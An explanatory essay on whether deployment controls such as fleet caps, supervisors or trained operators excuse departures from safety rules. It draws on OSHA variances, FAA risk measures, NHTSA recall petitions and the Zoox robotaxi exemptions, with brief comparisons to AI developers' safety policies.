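# Whether deployment controls excuse non-compliance with AI safety requirements

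## What it means to excuse a departure from a safety requirement

Governments write safety rules for the general case, and companies regularly argue that a rule should not bind them in their circumstances. In one common argument, the company admits, at least in part, that its product falls short of a rule, but says the shortfall does not matter because the product runs only in certain places, under supervision, for a small number of people or inside the company. Carmakers, aircraft makers and nuclear plant operators have argued this way, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do too.

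US workplace rules, for example, require employers to inspect and test mechanical power presses at least once a week. Suppose a workshop uses its press a few times a year and, instead of checking it weekly, inspects and tests it before each use. This breaks the letter of the rule, but under the *Field Operations Manual*, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handbook for inspectors, checking a seldom-used press before each use is enough to meet the rule's intent. The inspector records a "de minimis condition", a deviation with no direct or immediate effect on safety. It is much less clear how the inspector should treat a workshop that runs its press every day, skips the checks, and lets only its most experienced worker near the machine.

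A safety requirement is a binding duty meant to prevent harm. Legislatures and regulators set most safety requirements, but a developer's own policy counts as one where the law makes it binding. A purely voluntary policy is a commitment. The distinction matters in AI because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced policies on how they will test and control their most capable models, and many of the measures in those policies are voluntary. A departure is any failure to do what a requirement or commitment demands, whether or not harm follows. A deployment control limits who uses a system or where or when they use it, or sets the supervision under which it runs.

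### Three defences

The non-applicability argument is that the requirement does not cover the case, so there is no departure to excuse. The company has to show that its product, activity or place of use falls outside the scope of the rule as written, but it does not have to show that anyone is safe. For example, when an industry-specific standard and a general one cover the same hazard, OSHA gives precedence to the specific one, even if the general one is stricter. Inspectors therefore cannot apply the general rule on falls above 6 feet to workers connecting structural steel, because a separate steel rule covers them and starts at 30 feet.

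Lawmakers often limit a rule's scope on purpose. In *Unrules*, a study of how US authorities lift legal obligations, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) call these limits carveouts. A carveout exempts everyone who fits a category, and lawmakers create it when they adopt or amend the rule. A deployment control can bring a company within a carveout if the rule's scope depends on use. For example, a rule for vehicles on public roads does not cover a vehicle that never leaves a private site. Companies normally decide that a carveout covers them before they act, often without asking anyone, and defend that position later if a regulator disagrees. If they have misread the rule, they are in breach from the first day. A company may also change its position, as the robotaxi firm Zoox did when it moved from claiming compliance to relying on a conditional exemption.

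An employer who reads a standard correctly may still be cited. US law also requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and OSHA can enforce that general duty where no standard addresses the hazard. For example, the forklift standard has no seat belt requirement, but an employer who lets drivers leave their belts unfastened can be cited for the danger of tipping over.

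A company that makes the inconsequentiality argument concedes that the rule applies and that it departed from it, but claims that the departure has no significant effect on safety. One of OSHA's examples is a ladder with rungs 13 inches apart where the rule allows 12. The company has to show the effect of the departure itself. A clean accident record is rarely enough, because a small operation may go years without an accident by luck. Companies usually make this argument after an inspector has caught the departure. Disputes over AI safeguards can also begin after the fact, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI did following an incident in internal testing.

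Regulators sometimes decide in advance that a hazard is too small to regulate, and they can be badly wrong. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships from a water-pollution requirement because, as one official later said, "we thought that was not an important area to deal with". According to Coglianese and colleagues, ships then discharged ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades and brought in zebra mussels, which clog municipal pipes and cause millions of dollars of damage a year. By that account, the agency had assumed that the effect was small without ever showing it.

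A company making the equivalent-safety argument claims that other measures provide at least as much safety as the requirement would have. It accepts that the requirement guards against something real, and offers a compensatory measure, a protection that makes up for the missing one. Proving the claim requires a comparison, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sets out what this involves for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer must establish that the system is no worse than a comparator on defined dimensions of safety, and that differences in scope or data do not bias the comparison. Deployment controls make the second part difficult. For example, a driverless car's good record on dry suburban streets at noon does not show that it is as safe as a compliant car that people drive everywhere.

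An organization normally makes this argument before the departure, when it applies for an exemption, which is an authority's permission to depart from a requirement, usually for a limited time and on conditions. OSHA calls its version a variance and avoids the word "exemption", because the employer must still protect its workers by some other means. The employer must prove that its alternative keeps the workplace at least as safe and healthful as the standard would. A variance typically takes about a year to obtain, with public comment, and applies only to future conduct. OSHA often refuses employers who offer no alternative protection or who apply to escape a citation they are still contesting. When the Union Pacific Railroad asked to keep liquefied-gas containers closer to an important building than the 25-foot minimum, OSHA answered that this was "not as protective as standard", according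 to its *Denied and Withdrawn Variance Applications for 1995-2017*.

The same evidence carries less weight after a departure. An inspector may still class the departure as de minimis if the employer's protections are technically ahead of the standard and protect workers at least as well. But an employer that knows a rule requires specific steps and substitutes its own judgment can be cited for a willful violation, and OSHA need not show any bad motive. Who compares the protections with the standard therefore depends on whether the evidence is presented before or after the departure. A voluntary policy may leave that comparison entirely to the developer. For example, an earlier policy of the AI company Anthropic, quoted in *Silent Revision* (2026), let its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures with "the same level of assurance" as the company's own standard.

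### Exposure and consequence

A deployment control can change exposure, meaning how many people or events come into contact with a hazard and how often. A cap on the number of trips is one example. A control can also change what happens to a person who meets the hazard, as a supervisor with a brake pedal does.

In a hypothetical example, a rule keeps the risk of serious injury on a driverless shuttle to 1 per million trips. One company departs from the rule, and the risk on its shuttles rises to 3 per million.

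| Invented shuttle service | Trips a year | Serious injuries per million trips | Expected injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, full size | 10 million | 1 | 10 |
| Non-compliant, full size | 10 million | 3 | 30 |
| Non-compliant, capped | 1 million | 3 | 3 |
| Compliant, capped | 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| Non-compliant, full size, with supervisor | 10 million | 1.2 | 12 |

At full size, the departure raises expected injuries from 10 a year to 30. If the company caps the service at 1 million trips, it can expect 3 injuries a year, and it can truthfully tell the regulator that this is fewer than the full compliant service would cause. But each rider still bears triple the risk, and a compliant service of the same small size would injure 1 person a year. All of the improvement comes from running fewer trips, which the company could have done with compliant shuttles.

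The supervisor does lower the individual rider's risk. The departure added 2 injuries per million trips, and a supervisor who prevents 90% of those leaves 0.2. The total is then 1.2 per million, slightly above the 1 per million on compliant shuttles. The company might fairly reply that an alert supervisor would also prevent some of the injuries that happen on compliant shuttles. A supervisor who prevented two thirds of all injuries would bring the risk from 3 per million down to 1. A success rate is therefore of little use until the company shows which accidents the supervisor prevents.

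US aviation officials calculate the two quantities separately. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a draft guide from the Federal Aviation Administration, deals with faults that come to light in airliners already in service. Its "fleet risk" is the number of deaths that analysts expect from a fault over the remaining life of the affected fleet, if nobody corrects it. For a fault with a constant failure rate the formula is:

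Fleet risk = (F × U × Σ × T) × CP × (FIR × EO)

F is the frequency of the fault, U is how much each airplane flies, Σ is the number of airplanes and T is the period. CP is the probability that the fault leads to an unsafe outcome such as a crash, FIR is the probability that a person exposed to that outcome dies, and EO is the number of people aboard. "Individual risk", the chance of a fatal injury per flight hour, is F × CP × FIR, so it does not depend on the number of airplanes or how much they fly. Grounding half the airplanes halves the fleet risk but does not change the individual risk.

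The draft's guideline for fleet risk is 3 expected deaths (for airplanes with 150 or more people aboard), and its guideline for individual risk is one fatal injury per 10 million flight hours. It also advises that airliners should not carry commercial passengers "for any period" at an individual risk above one per 100,000 flight hours. These figures do not bind the agency. Still, an operator cannot meet the individual guideline by having a small fleet or by averaging risk across it, because FAA analysts use the individual risk for the part of the fleet where it is highest.

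OSHA's workplace inspectors give exposure more weight at the outset. They may cite a hazardous condition only if they can document that employees were exposed to it, and they should not issue a citation for a potential exposure that an effectively enforced safety programme makes unlikely. A control that keeps people away from a hazard can therefore prevent a citation. But once employees have been exposed, OSHA disregards the probability of an accident when deciding whether a violation is serious, and considers it only when grading the violation's gravity. Chemical manufacturers must classify the hazards of their products whether or not their own employees are exposed, which makes sense because the chemicals leave the site. Limiting the number of people who use an AI system likewise helps only if the users are the people in danger.

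### Why a regulator may refuse a sound argument, or accept one

Even if the shuttle company finds a supervisor good enough to meet the rule, or persuades the regulator that 3 injuries a year is tolerable, the regulator may still refuse because other companies will ask for the same treatment. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States, advises agencies to treat parties in similar situations alike. Ten companies with a million riskier trips each would produce 30 injuries a year, the total that the cap was supposed to avoid.

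An exception can spread widely, as it has for medical devices in the US. A route known as 510(k) lets a device skip full premarket approval if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already approved. Coglianese and colleagues cite a 2011 finding that only 1% of devices went through full approval, and quote a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, who called the route "a little loophole" that "became the rule". They also report that 70% of recalls of high-risk devices from 2005 to 2009 involved 510(k) products, though this is weaker evidence against the route than it seems, since most devices take it. OSHA tries to limit such spread by restricting each variance to the named employers and workplaces, so a competitor has to apply for its own.

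Controls can also lapse in ways that built-in safeguards don't. A second set of brakes stays on the vehicle, but a supervisor may get bored, and a cap may be renegotiated once the service is popular. If the hypothetical supervisor paid attention on only half of the trips, the average risk would be 2.1 per million. OSHA checks for lapses with follow-up inspections, and an employer that breaks the conditions of its variance must comply with the original standard. Voluntary policies may have no such enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some AI developers had made their published commitments vaguer or weaker from one version to the next without clear justification, though it cautions that the companies' internal practices may not have changed.

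A safety rule has benefits beyond directly preventing injuries. Anyone with a tape measure can check a 12-inch gap between rungs, while evaluating an argument that wider gaps with better training are equally safe takes expertise, time and considerable trust in the employer's data. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that reviewing such arguments is subjective, so inadequate ones might sometimes pass, and that regulators who rely on industry for information may develop less expertise of their own. Excusing some companies and not others also puts public trust at risk, because the agency may look biased even when it has good reasons. Coglianese and colleagues argue that US law puts fewer checks on officials who lift obligations than on officials who impose them.

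However, rules become outdated. Regulators may require a part by name because every machine has it at the time, and the rule then blocks a newer design that does the same job better without it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that specific rules for AI may lock in poor practices and give developers little incentive to do more than the rules require. Some regulators allow exceptions. For example, OSHA grants experimental variances to employers who want to test a new method of protection, and its inspectors may excuse an employer who follows a proposed standard instead of the current one, provided that workers clearly get equal or greater protection.

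ACUS likewise suggests that agencies let companies apply for a waiver by showing that their conduct will achieve the same purpose as full compliance. It also suggests that an agency consider revising a regulation if it grants many similar waivers. Revision takes longer, but it allows public comment, and the new rule applies to every company, including those that never asked for a waiver.

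## US vehicle recalls: the argument that trained drivers make a fault harmless

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards that cover everything from airbags to the symbols on dashboard switches. A manufacturer that has sold vehicles that fall short of a standard must normally recall them, which means notifying the owners and fixing the fault for free. However, it can formally ask NHTSA to excuse it from the recall on the ground that the shortfall is "inconsequential to motor vehicle safety".

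Truck and bus makers can argue that their vehicles are driven by trained professionals, who will cope with a fault that might confuse other people. Makers of family cars can't easily use this argument. In 2019 NHTSA gave driver training as one of its reasons for excusing about 225,000 trucks with the wrong text on a brake warning. In March 2026 it rejected the argument when Daimler Coaches made it for 538 buses with badly lit controls.

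### How a manufacturer asks to avoid a recall

Section 30118 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, requires a manufacturer to notify the government and the vehicles' owners once it "decides in good faith" that a vehicle does not comply with a standard. Under subsection (d), the Secretary of Transportation, whose powers NHTSA exercises here, "shall exempt" the manufacturer if the Secretary decides that the noncompliance is inconsequential. Section 30120(h) provides the same exemption from the duty to repair. This wording gives NHTSA discretion to decide whether a fault is inconsequential, but once it decides that a fault is, it cannot insist on a recall, even if it fears that other companies will ask for the same treatment.

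The steps have changed little since 1977. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for Inconsequential Defect or Noncompliance* (2002), usually called part 556, a manufacturer that discovers a noncompliance has 30 days to petition. It must attach its report of the noncompliance, state how many vehicles are involved and set out all its data and arguments. NHTSA publishes a summary of the petition, invites public comment and then publishes its decision. The manufacturer is excused from notifying owners and providing a repair only if NHTSA grants the petition.

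Any interested person may appeal in writing, and NHTSA may reverse a decision if it receives new data. For example, General Motors appealed after NHTSA denied its petition about noncompliant lamps in 2001, according to the agency's *General Motors Corporation; Notice of Appeal of Denial of Petition* (2002). Formally, a petition does not concede that anything is wrong with the vehicles. But a manufacturer that has just reported its own noncompliance can hardly deny it, so the dispute is about whether the noncompliance matters.

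A successful petition covers only vehicles that had already left the manufacturer's control when the manufacturer discovered the problem. A separate section of the law bans the sale of noncompliant vehicles, so once the manufacturer tells a dealer about the fault, the dealer may not sell any it still has. A company that wants to put noncompliant vehicles on the road needs an exemption in advance, the route Zoox eventually took.

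Part 556 sets no deadline for NHTSA to decide a petition. Daimler Coaches petitioned in August 2020. NHTSA opened the petition for comment in March 2024 and refused it two years later, when the newest of the buses was seven years old and the oldest almost 17. Even an unsuccessful petition can therefore delay a recall for much of a vehicle's life.

### What counts as inconsequential

Congress created the exemption in 1974 and left "inconsequential" undefined. The Department of Transportation planned to define it in a regulation but never did. NHTSA relied on dictionaries in *Ford Motor Company; Denial of Petition for Inconsequentiality* (2021), a decision on airbag inflators that might explode. It concluded that a manufacturer must show that the risk is unimportant or that people can safely ignore it.

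NHTSA has granted some petitions about printed information. In the early 1980s it excused Suzuki for a motorcycle label that gave the maximum loaded weight as 60 pounds. The ratings for the two axles, 330 and 540 pounds, were directly below on the same label, so a rider could see that the figure was a misprint. But in 2017 NHTSA refused to excuse Michelin for tires that did not show the maximum load and its inflation pressure in both metric and English units. Manufacturers face a heavier burden when a part does not perform as the standard requires, and NHTSA rarely excuses potential failures of seat belts or airbags.

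NHTSA's test concerns the person who experiences the kind of event the recall would guard against. Suppose a noncompliant seat belt would fail in one crash in a thousand. NHTSA asks what would happen to the passenger in that crash, and gives the manufacturer no credit for the 999 crashes in which the belt held. This test is stricter than the FAA's measure of individual risk, which falls if a fault becomes rarer.

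NHTSA also gives little weight to a clean accident record, because people may have had problems they didn't report. It quotes a federal court that wrote in 1977, in a case against General Motors, that past "good luck and swift reaction" might not continue.

### Small fleets and rare use

Under this test, manufacturers can rarely excuse a fault by arguing that few people will be exposed to it. In 2001, NHTSA refused a petition from Mercedes-Benz that cited the small number of vehicles affected. In 2016, it refused one from Morgan, which argued that it built very few of its three-wheeled cars and that owners would probably not drive them much. That same year, it told Aston Martin that people seldom become trapped in vehicles but that the consequences matter when they do. NHTSA cited all three decisions when it refused Ford's petition in 2021, and added that manufacturers also cannot rely on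 the small percentage of vehicles likely to show a fault.

This makes sense because a small fleet causes less harm in total but is also cheaper to repair, so the case for repairing each vehicle hardly changes. Designing the repair, however, costs about the same for 500 vehicles as for 50,000. The owner of a rare car also needs working brakes as much as the owner of a common one.

The argument has also failed when a manufacturer applied it to a part that drivers seldom use. Motor Coach Industries (MCI) had fitted about 15,454 coaches with the wrong glazing in a small window low in the front door. It argued that drivers did not need the window for driving and that its value was "very limited" even for parking. NHTSA replied in *Motor Coach Industries, Inc., Denial of Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2025) that parking counts as driving, and that a small child might be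 standing outside the window at dusk.

MCI also damaged its own case by first telling NHTSA that the glazing let through at least 70% of light, as the standard requires, and later measuring about 20%. It then argued that the driver could still see out well enough because the stairwell inside the coach was so dark. NHTSA did not accept that this would hold in the evening or in bad weather. It also noted that the glazing was exempt from several tests of impact, fracture and abrasion that compliant glass must pass, and that MCI had not shown why those tests were irrelevant.

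The oldest decision of this kind that NHTSA still discusses is from 1982 and concerns National Coach, a bus maker. The rear axle weight rating on its buses was too low, and a full load of passengers could lead to an overloaded axle. National Coach argued that most of its buses did not run full, and that nobody had complained. This was a claim about deployment, although the company had no way to hold operators to it. NHTSA, looking back on the case in the Ford decision, explained that it had investigated many overloaded suspensions and that other manufacturers had recalled vehicles for similar faults. It had also reasoned that even if the current owners knew about the problem, later owners probably would not find out without a recall. (Its 1982 notice called the fault a noncompliance, but NHTSA had in fact treated it as a safety defect. The same exemption covers defects.)

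NHTSA has not been perfectly consistent about how much exposure matters. In 1991 it excused General Motors for a high-beam indicator light on the dashboard that could go out for various periods. According to Daimler, which later cited the decision, NHTSA considered that drivers need the light only at night, when they do a comparatively small part of their driving. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's later statements that the share of people affected does not decide whether a fault is excused.

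NHTSA's test concerns what happens when someone encounters the hazard, and a trained driver, like the supervisor on the hypothetical shuttle, may change that. Truck and bus makers therefore had some reason to expect arguments about driver training to succeed where arguments about small fleets had failed.

### The Mack and Volvo trucks

Many heavy trucks have air brakes, which run on compressed air, and the driver needs to know if the pressure falls too low. The standard for controls and displays, FMVSS 101, requires the low-pressure warning light to carry the words "Brake Air". Mack and Volvo found in 2018 that about 95,000 Mack trucks and 130,000 Volvo trucks did not show those words. The trucks had other warnings, including lamps, gauges and alarms, and many also displayed a message such as "Low System Air Pressure".

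NHTSA excused both companies in a decision that appeared in the Federal Register in December 2019. It gave five reasons:

1. Each truck has a red indicator that lights up when the pressure is low.
2. An alarm sounds at the same time, which prompts the driver to look at the other indicators.
3. Two gauges show the pressure in numbers, with the low range in red.
4. The brakes themselves work as they should.
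5. Professionals mostly drive these trucks, and they will monitor their vehicles and learn what the warnings mean.

The agency then concluded that the lamps, alarm and gauges together gave the driver adequate notice. It did not mention professional drivers in that conclusion, and the first four reasons would probably have been enough without the fifth.

The fifth reason is the weakest. NHTSA cited no data on how professional drivers respond to these warnings. It described the trucks as "predominately" commercial and set no condition on who could drive them. This was generous by the reasoning it had applied to National Coach, since a haulage company can also sell a truck to someone who doesn't know about the missing words, although that buyer would still see a red light and hear an alarm.

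### The Daimler buses

Daimler's 538 Setra touring buses broke the same standard in two ways. The symbol on the hazard warning switch did not light up, and the driver could not dim the symbols for the windshield defroster and for the heating and air conditioning. The standard requires these symbols to light up when the headlamps are on and to have at least two levels of brightness.

Daimler described the hazard switch as a 19-by-40-millimeter toggle at eye level immediately to the driver's right, and the only red switch in that area. It clicked when pressed, and both turn signals in the instrument cluster then flashed. Daimler expected street lighting and the glow of the instruments to make the switch visible at night, and added that professional drivers would know where everything was. It also cited earlier petitions that NHTSA had granted for vehicles with trained drivers, including the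 Mack and Volvo decision and a grant to the truck makers Autocar and Hino, also under FMVSS 101.

NHTSA twice rejected the argument about training in *Daimler Coaches North America, LLC, Denial of Petition* (2026). It wrote that the standard sets a baseline for all drivers, whatever their training or experience, and that even professionals can lose concentration or make mistakes because of poor lighting. Its worst case was a driver with a burst tire on a dark rural road, searching for the hazard light switch instead of watching the road. At highway speed, the bus would travel more than 150 feet during a two-second delay in turning on the lights. A windshield can also fog up within seconds, and the agency was concerned that a defroster symbol the driver cannot dim might cause glare or be too faint to check at a glance.

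NHTSA asserted parts of its argument without support. For example, it gave no source for the two seconds. Its claim that a badly lit switch breaks the driver's "muscle memory" seems to favor Daimler, because a driver who has used the same bus for years can often reach for a switch without looking. The agency's point is stronger for a driver who is new to the bus or moves between models. But Daimler had to make the case, and it submitted photographs and the results of a glare test in a dark tunnel. NHTSA objected that the light on real roads keeps changing and that drivers differ in how well they adapt to it. A trial of how quickly professional drivers could find the switch in the dark would have addressed the main dispute more directly.

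### Why the two decisions differed

NHTSA gave little explanation for why training counted in 2019 and not in 2026. It wrote only that the Mack and Volvo ruling depended on the specifics of that case and was not binding precedent. It criticized a "continual lack of the required functionality" in Daimler's buses, but it did so to distinguish them from the 1991 General Motors decision, in which the dashboard light went out only some of the time.

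A missing function is still the most plausible explanation. The table compares what the drivers had with what their training had to supply.

| | Mack and Volvo brake warning | Daimler hazard switch | Daimler defroster and climate controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | The words "Brake Air" | Any light on the symbol | Dimming |
| What the driver still had | Red lamp, alarm and gauges | Red switch in a fixed place, with flashing signals once it was on | Lit symbols at one brightness |
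| What training had to supply | The meaning of the warnings | The position of the switch in the dark | Familiarity with the controls, despite possible glare |
| Decision | Excused | Refused | Refused |

The trucks still alerted the driver with an alarm, which can be noticed even by someone who is tired or distracted. Training only helped the driver interpret it. The unlit hazard switch on the bus gave no such prompt, and the flashing signals only confirmed that the driver had found it. Daimler was therefore relying on the driver's memory to replace a function of the bus, at a moment when the driver might be under great stress.

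This explanation fits the other controls less well. The defroster symbol was lit, and Daimler reported that the climate controls caused no glare in its test. Drivers could not adjust the light, but it worked, so they arguably lost less than they would without the words on a brake warning. NHTSA may simply have become stricter. If it had held in 2019 that a standard protects all drivers regardless of their training, it could not have given its fifth reason for excusing the trucks.

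Earlier decisions carry some weight with NHTSA, though none binds it. Mack and Volvo filed their petitions 25 days late, and NHTSA accepted them partly because it had granted similar ones before. A manufacturer can therefore learn from past grants, but it cannot rely on a sentence about professional drivers in one of them.

Manufacturers have made a similar argument about ordinary owners. Fiat, whose cars had undercarriages that corroded too early, claimed that careful owners had adequate warning. NHTSA answered in 1980 that the average owner does not inspect the underside of a car, and that corrosion inside the metal may not be visible. A user's skill or care can only compensate for a fault the user can notice in time.

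### Evidence from models and tests

Ford's petition was about a fault that no driver could notice. About 3.04 million of its vehicles had airbag inflators made by Takata. Heat and humidity can degrade the propellant in these inflators, which may then burst in a crash and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. By January 2021, ruptured Takata inflators had killed 18 people in the United States, although almost all the recalls up to then had involved an older type without a drying agent. Ford's inflators had the drying agent, and Ford argued that they were aging safely.

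Ford relied partly on a model of how the inflators would age, which predicted that even the most exposed vehicles in Miami would take more than 25 years to reach a 1 in 10,000 probability of failure. After allowing for scrapped cars and the chance of a crash, Ford expected about 0.06 ruptures among some 114,000 vehicles in Florida by their 26th year. NHTSA objected that the Florida vehicles were less than 4% of those in the petition, and that Ford had not explained why it stopped counting at 26 years.

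That objection was fair, but it would not have been enough to reject the model, because applying Florida's rate to all 3.04 million vehicles gives fewer than two ruptures by the same age. Even that is probably too high, since most states are cooler. NHTSA had stronger evidence from inflators that had spent years in Ford vehicles. Three of them had reached pressures between 60 and 70 megapascals in tests, which the agency took as a sign of deterioration and possible future ruptures. The model did not fit this evidence well, and Ford had cited only 1,460 firing tests, about 0.05% of the affected population.

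Ford also argued that its inflators were better than a version in Nissan cars. NHTSA replied that doing better than another company's defective product does not make a defect inconsequential. The useful comparison is with a compliant product, as in 2013, when NHTSA excused the lighting company Osram Sylvania after finding that its noncompliant light source did not expose people to significantly greater risk than a similar compliant one.

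Tesla compared its cars with compliant ones but measured the wrong thing. The low beams on about 19,917 Model 3 and Model Y cars sent too much light into a zone that starts 10 degrees above the horizontal, where the limit is 125 candela. The supplier tested 25 lamps from each side of the car and measured up to 230.1 candela, 84% over the limit. Tesla argued that this light could not dazzle anyone because it went well above the road.

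To support this, Tesla used a test designed for adaptive headlamps, which adjust their beams to avoid dazzling other drivers. In the one scenario it ran, with an oncoming car at 60 miles per hour, the glare stayed within the permitted limit. A member of the public pointed out that the test has eight scenarios and that Tesla had chosen one on a straight road. The commenter also explained that upward light is limited mainly because rain, snow and fog scatter that light back into drivers' eyes, an effect called veiling glare.

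NHTSA agreed with the commenter and denied the petition in July 2026. Tesla had tested under a clear sky on a dry road. The procedure was also not designed to detect veiling glare, so running the other seven scenarios would not have supplied the missing evidence. Dry-weather results could at most have supported an exemption for cars that are not driven in the wet. Tesla did not propose such a limit, and it would have been hard to enforce on private owners.

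NHTSA also gave little weight to the fact that Tesla's headlamps exceeded the limit by less than General Motors' had. The General Motors headlamps had measured 450 to 470 candela in the same zone, and the agency refused to excuse them in 2022. Tesla had not shown that its lamps would avoid veiling glare, even with a smaller excess.

Tesla (2026) says it first decided to recall the cars in March 2024, a month before it petitioned. After its petition was refused, it filed a new recall for 20,349 vehicles on August 4, 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V507* (2026). It planned to start writing to owners on September 15, two and a half years after that first decision, and was still developing the repair.

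## Zoox robotaxis: from claimed compliance to a conditional exemption

Daimler and Tesla found their noncompliances after building the vehicles, but Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, left parts out on purpose. Its car has four inward-facing seats, and it has no steering wheel or pedals because software does all the driving (Fortune, 2026). Several US vehicle standards require equipment that only a human driver would use.

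Zoox first argued that its car complied with federal safety standards. NHTSA disagreed, and in August 2025 Zoox accepted an exemption that let it give free rides on certain roads. A second exemption, which took effect on July 31, 2026, allows a paid service with up to 2,500 cars a year for two years. NHTSA based it on a finding that the car is at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

### Zoox certifies its own car

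Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). NHTSA does not approve new models, but it may check them afterwards. Zoox certified its car on June 30, 2022. That September, NHTSA ordered the company to explain the certification. Zoox (2022) sent a 29-page answer that relied partly on tests and partly on its own reading of the rules.

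The tests covered most of the standards. Zoox had assessed 20 with NHTSA's published procedures and four more with minor adjustments to those procedures. For another three, it had to devise its own way to control the car, presumably because the vehicle had no controls for a test driver to use.

Zoox's position was closer to arguing that some rules did not apply to its vehicle. It wrote that "not all FMVSS (or parts thereof) apply to all vehicle designs". Where a provision seemed to require a manual control, Zoox considered the provision's safety purpose and origins. NHTSA had sometimes read its own standards this way. For example, a standard with wording from 1968 restricted when an engine starter could work. Read literally, it ruled out a hybrid car that stopped and restarted its engine. In 1999 NHTSA told the car's manufacturer that it would apply the restriction only to a driver starting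 the engine.

This precedent helps Zoox less than it seems. The hybrid's manufacturer had a written interpretation from NHTSA, whereas Zoox told the agency about its plans, offered a briefing and then certified on its own interpretation. Zoox also stretched the reasoning used for the hybrid. A rule about drivers starting engines can reasonably have no effect when the driver doesn't start the engine, but the brake pedal rule requires a specific part that Zoox's car lacks.

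Zoox also emphasized that it would own and run every car itself, so the cars would stay "in our direct control at all times" and it could resolve any safety problem quickly. This deployment control could affect how much harm a fault caused, but it could not show that the car met the standards, which apply to the vehicle regardless of who owns it. Zoox repeated the passage almost word for word in 2025, when it was asking for an exemption and the point was more relevant.

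### An inquiry without a ruling

NHTSA opened a formal inquiry covering 64 vehicles in March 2023. Its staff inspected two of them and in December 2024 sent Zoox a report whose findings NHTSA (2025) later summarized as "multiple apparent noncompliances". The agency called Zoox an outlier in the industry for certifying such a vehicle instead of seeking an exemption.

In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that it had certified the cars in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards. It acknowledged NHTSA's position that even a driverless car needs certain hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors. But it pointed out that NHTSA had previously accepted that such a car needs no driver's seat and can do without some manual controls. If that is right, a manufacturer could reasonably have been unsure which controls it still had to fit.

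Zoox made the request expecting to keep running its existing robotaxis on public roads while NHTSA considered it, and expecting a grant to settle the inquiry. On August 4, 2025, NHTSA granted the exemption and closed the inquiry. It required Zoox to cover or remove every statement that the cars complied with all the standards. The exemption did not cover certain 2023 models, which Zoox had already taken off public roads.

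NHTSA closed the case without ruling on whether the 2022 certification was valid. Another company could in principle rely on the same reading of the standards, but it would have to expect the same findings from an inspection.

### The two exemption routes

Section 30114(a) of title 49 of the U.S. Code allows NHTSA to exempt noncompliant vehicles for seven purposes: research, investigations, demonstrations, training, competitive racing events, show, and display. NHTSA calls these special exemptions and decides on them by letter. The vehicle's intended use has to fit one of the purposes, but the applicant does not have to prove that the vehicle is as safe as a compliant one.

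Until April 2025, NHTSA gave special exemptions under this program only to imported vehicles, because its regulations for them covered only imports. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025. Zoox builds its cars in the United States, so it could not use the program when it certified them in 2022. It applied six weeks after NHTSA opened the program to domestic vehicles, and NHTSA announced Zoox's exemption as the program's first for American-built vehicles.

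Section 30113 provides for general exemptions, under which a manufacturer may sell noncompliant vehicles or use them commercially. NHTSA must publish the application, invite comments and publish its decision. It must also find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the vehicle safety law, and that at least one of four grounds applies:

1. Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
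2. The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
3. The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering its safety.
4. Compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of nonexempt vehicles.

Only manufacturers that build fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year can seek an exemption for hardship, which lasts up to three years. An exemption on any of the other grounds lets a manufacturer build up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year for up to two years.

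Zoox relied on the overall-safety ground, which compares whole vehicles, rather than the safety-feature ground, which compares one feature with one standard. Under the overall-safety ground, an applicant can in principle offset a weakness in one place with a strength in another. The cap of 2,500 vehicles applies even after NHTSA has found the vehicle to be equally safe, and its practical use is to limit the damage if that finding is wrong.

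### The conditions of August 2025

Zoox asked for a special exemption to demonstrate a taxi service in Foster City and San Francisco, California, and in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. NHTSA (2025) granted it, subject to 28 conditions. The table lists the main conditions and how each affects risk.

| Condition | What Zoox had to do | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet size | Run at most 50 cars at a time until it had filed a month of reports and data and met with NHTSA | Less exposure |
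| Fares | Earn no revenue from fares | Less exposure, indirectly |
| Roads | Stay on the listed routes and areas | Less exposure |
| Weather | Avoid heavy rain, snow, heavy fog or smoke, winds above 25 mph, and very wet or icy roads | Less exposure to difficult driving |
| Passengers | Carry no child under 8, and nobody under 18 without an adult | Less exposure of children |
| Speed | Keep to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 in Foster City and 45 in Clark County, or less where the posted limit was lower | Less harm per event |
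| Remote assistant | Keep a trained employee on duty, ready to make any car stop or pull over | Less harm per event |
| Recovery staff | Be able to send people to any car and move it to a safe place | Less harm per event |
| Seat belts and horn | Fit a belt at every seat, and a horn audible from 200 feet | Less harm per event |
| Labels and notices | Tell riders, before they boarded and inside the car, that it was exempt | Little direct effect |
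| Reports | Report crashes and injuries within one business day, other safety risks within five, and system failures monthly | None directly, but NHTSA could intervene |

The speed limits probably did the most to protect an individual rider or pedestrian. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car has more than three times as much energy at 45 mph as at 25. A slower car also has more time to stop, which should prevent some collisions. The road and weather limits also reduce individual risk if they keep the car away from situations in which it drives badly.

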